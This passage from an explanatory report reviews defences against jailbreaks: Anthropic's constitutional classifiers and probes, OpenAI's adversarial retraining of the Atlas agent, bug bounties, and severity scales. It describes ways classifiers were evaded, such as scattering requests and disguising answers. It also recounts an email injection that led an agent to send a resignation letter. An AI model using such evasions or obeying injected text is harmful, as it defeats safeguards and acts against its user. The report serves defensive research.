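A developer can also prepare for attacks that nobody has yet reported. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safety classifiers that Anthropic trains from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is and is not allowed. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but not helping someone acquire restricted ones.

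A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers, some that the developer's rules allow and some that they forbid. Programs then translate them, reword them and wrap them in known jailbreaks, while another model invents further attacks. Anthropic fine-tunes one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if that likelihood gets too high. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and repeats the process.

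Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours and earned $95,000 in total. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

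Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of the participants' prompts to compare the layers of defence. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without refusal training and 14% against one with it. Adding the request classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training made little difference in this sample, but it may help more against cruder requests, because the participants had written their prompts to get past the classifiers, often by making the questions sound innocent.

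A more practical version reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The test included kinds of jailbreak that the training had left out, but again no attacker adapted to the finished classifiers.

### A successor that fixed the first version's weaknesses

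*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing soon uncovered two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking material and have the model reassemble it, or they could have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. Such tricks also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that harm the answers less.

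Their first repair was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so the larger one examined only about a tenth of the traffic.

In the final system, a linear probe does the first screening. The probe is a simple formula that reads the main model's internal activity as it writes and gives a harmfulness score at each token. Because the main model has already done the calculations, the probe costs almost nothing to run. Training it presents a difficulty: a harmful answer often starts with harmless sentences, and a label for the whole answer would teach the probe to flag those too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token t by

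weight of token t = exp(zₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(z/τ) over all tokens)

where z is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. With τ = 1, a harmless-looking passage with a score of −2 and a suspicious one with a score of 3 get weights of 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In use, it sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the final score combines the two in nearly equal parts.

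The table compares the four systems. A high-risk attack produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions, and a universal jailbreak did so on all eight.

| System | Computing cost, relative to first version | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk attacks found | Universal jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 |
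| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in extra computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% more computation when it guards Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% in the original study. Relative to the first version in the table, the drop is only about a third.

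The evidence of better security is more limited. If the first version's rate of high-risk attacks had continued unchanged, testers would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The combined results from the three newer systems are more convincing, with 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, less than half the first version's rate. However, the systems guarded different models, and testers worked under different bounty terms.

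The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to discover. Testers reported that universal jailbreaks for the first version had taken an average of 27 hours each.

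### Retraining a browser agent

Anthropic's repairs mostly concern classifiers, but OpenAI has also retrained a released model itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects the Atlas browser's agent, which reads web pages and emails and can click, type and send messages for the user.

An attacking language model writes a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs OpenAI's agent on the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to improve the injection before trying again. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for injections that work. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that succeed against the current one. The company says it has delivered one such version to all Atlas users, along with other changes to its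 safeguards.

In one attack that the system discovered, an email in the user's inbox contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

OpenAI continued adversarial training after release, which answers the claim that a trained defence can't respond to new attacks. Its automated attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it sees the agent's full reasoning, which the company doesn't show them. OpenAI reports that this attacker found strategies missing from its human testing and from outside reports, but it doesn't report how many attacks people found that the attacker missed. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people broke defences that an automated search did not.

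OpenAI gives no attack success rates, false alarm rates or computing costs for the retrained agent, so outsiders can't tell how much the repair achieved. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 in a similar way, adaptive attacks still often succeeded against it. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly.

Outside specialists can act as the attackers. OpenAI describes repeated rounds in which the UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks in prototype safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again.

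### Reporting a jailbreak

A developer can repair only the flaws it knows about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceX's AI division, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

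Bounties have drawbacks too. For weapons-related jailbreaks, OpenAI and Anthropic require participants to sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their findings without permission, even after a repair, so a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be reported to only one of those companies. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report and tell other affected companies.

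Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages developers from acknowledging reports, because a record of known flaws could help someone prove negligence. They propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, alert every affected developer and let the flaws be published after developers have had a limited time to repair them. Software security has had one since 1988. Both look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from the proposal, but the unanswered email is a concrete example of the problem.

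### Deciding which jailbreaks matter

The dispute over Fable 5 also exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In early July 2026, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity, which it had been developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale asks four questions:

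- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level but not lower it. If a jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops and the level is 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw first would have been serious, but one that led a model to find it today would score 0, because every scanner detects it.

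Anthropic says the Amazon researchers' technique gave them nothing they couldn't have got from weaker models, so it would presumably also score 0. A government assessor who worried about what else the technique might unlock could score it higher. The scale therefore makes the disagreement easier to state but doesn't settle it, and the developer usually does the scoring. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying protective measures as soon as it confirms their severity.

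Other scales measure different things. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 10 that the AI security group 0DIN uses to sort reports. The score is based on how much forbidden content a model produces. In November, the industry's Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating modelled on the one for ordinary software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

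### When a repair comes too late

In the main cases here, the attacks came from Amazon's researchers, paid testers and OpenAI's own attacking model. None of the accounts describes a developer catching a criminal's jailbreak in use and repairing the system in response. Friendly testers are useful substitutes if they find the same attacks as criminals and find them first, but they may miss some. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's search had found none for that model.

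Repairing a defence quickly matters as much as detecting the attack. Suppose attackers need 30 hours of work, about four working days, to find a jailbreak, and each repair forces them to start again. If the developer takes 18 days to notice and repair each jailbreak, attackers have a working one 82% of the time. If the developer takes one day, the figure is 20%. With one-day repairs and a search of 100 hours, as was needed for the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier, it falls to about 7%. Fast repairs help more when the original defence makes attacks hard to find, which is a reason to use adversarial training before release even if the developer can update the model later.

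The assumption that attackers must start again after a repair favours the developer. Each repair trains the classifier on known attacks, and the next attack may avoid whatever it learned. Attackers got past the first constitutional classifiers by scattering requests and disguising answers, and experts later defeated a system designed to stop those methods. A repair can also add false alarms, as the one to Fable 5 did. A developer who broadens the filter after every report may end up with something like the prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

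Peng and colleagues point out that rapid repair suits harms that build up over many uses, such as spam or fraud. It is a poor defence where a few answers could do great damage, and it can't fix a copy of a model that an attacker has already downloaded.
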